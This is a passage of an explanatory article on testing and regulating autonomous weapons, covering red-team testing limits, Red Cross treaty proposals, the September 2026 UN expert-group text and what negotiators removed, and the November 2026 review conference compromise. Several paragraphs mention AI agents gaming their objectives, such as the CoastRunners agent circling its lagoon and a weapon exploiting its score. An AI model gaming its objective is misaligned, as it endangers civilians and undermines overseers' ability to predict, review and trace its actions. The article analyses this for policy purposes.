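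Human Rights Watch argues that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. It also says that it is hard to prove an AI system reliable with formal methods, so developers rely mainly on simulations and operational trials, which give only partial evidence of reliability.

Tests are good at finding common failures, but a *red team*, a group that plays the enemy, can search for rarer conditions that make the weapon fail. One success proves that a weakness exists. If the team finds nothing, testers can't use the rule of three to bound the weapon's failure rate, because the team chose its trials rather than sampling them from the conditions of war.

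Operational limits make tests more informative. A weapon that operates for one hour over open sea meets far fewer situations than one that searches a city for a day, so the same 300 trials can cover a larger share of what it will encounter.

### The Red Cross proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people and those that are unpredictable, meaning that users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain the weapons' effects. It wants restrictions on the rest. Its 2021 position called for limits on the area, duration and scale of their use, and the ICRC (2026) also proposed limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature.

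The ban on targeting people would cover drones like those reportedly tested near Bakhmut. Sensors would then not have to recognize whether a soldier was surrendering or badly wounded. But the ban would not protect a launcher's crew from a weapon aimed at the launcher. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would rule out the bus temporarily carrying soldiers and the propane tank in Zaporizhzhia. It would also rule out some lawful targets, such as a civilian building that an army has turned into a headquarters.

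The ban on unpredictable weapons is the most relevant to unknown exploits but also the hardest to apply. Someone would have to decide how well a weapon must be understood, and a clean test record isn't enough to decide this for a learned agent facing a new enemy. The ban gives less protection against exploits that people already understand, because those are predictable. For example, people who have watched the CoastRunners agent circle its lagoon can predict that it will do so again.

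### The UN text of September 2026

States have been discussing these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. Its expert group adopted a set of "elements of an instrument" by consensus on 4 September. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarized them the following week, according to the United Nations' machine transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. IANS relays Washington Post and Human Rights Watch accounts of what negotiators removed.

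| Subject | What the text kept | What negotiators removed |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | People must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances | Requirements that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", and references to explainability |
| Control | Human control and judgement to ensure compliance with the law | Human review, before an attack, of targets that AI identifies |
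| Responsibility | Measures on responsibility and accountability | References to traceability |
| Scope | International humanitarian law, and measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life | International law more generally, and references to design and development |

Neither the chair's summary nor IANS mentions the Red Cross's proposed limits on target types. In 2023 the same group had recommended that states limit target types, duration, area and scale when necessary.

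According to the Post, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day. Austria's delegate complained of important deletions and late changes by "a few delegations", without naming them. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that no part had consensus until the whole text did, so delegations could still reopen clauses that had seemed settled.

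Some of the deletions matter more than others for gaming. The word "reliable" would have offered little protection, since an agent can reliably exploit its score. Human review would have given someone a chance to stop each bad strike, but only if that person could recognize it as bad. Removing traceability makes it harder to find out afterwards whether a weapon gamed its objective, misread its sensors or followed a bad order.

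### Whether to write new law

Russia's delegate said that existing humanitarian law fully applies to these weapons and that there was no convincing case for more bans or restrictions. He argued that they could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. The United States also largely favours letting states set their own controls under existing law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. tv3.lt's *Rusija ir Ukraina jau išbando, o JT ieško būdų apriboti* reports that the United States proposed taking five years to write a non-binding document.

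Supporters of a treaty argue that separate national rules would lead to conflicting interpretations of the law. Austria said that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the remaining disputes. By August, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate from the group's text, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October, 50 states proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol. That month, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5 in favour of negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China was among the nine states that abstained.

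Existing law already covers these weapons, as Russia argues, but it gives engineers few specific limits to design for. A duty to do everything feasible to verify a target doesn't specify how long a drone may search or how many strikes it may make. The landmine protocol shows that a treaty can set numerical limits that engineers can test. However, a treaty would not bind the United States and Russia if they refused to join it, and a voluntary standard that they followed might change more weapons.

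The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Le Poidevin (2026) had reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that both countries looked set to oppose binding negotiations. According to RBC-Ukraine, diplomats told The Guardian that Russia deliberately prolonged the discussions while the US delegation sought a statement everyone could accept. The same report lists France and Germany among the countries that favoured a non-binding agreement, although both had joined the October call for a negotiating mandate.

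The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Government experts have two years to develop an instrument by consensus and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding treaty was "still open", while the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. Human Rights Watch's Bonnie Docherty said states can agree a treaty in 15 months, but under the consensus rule a single country can block one.
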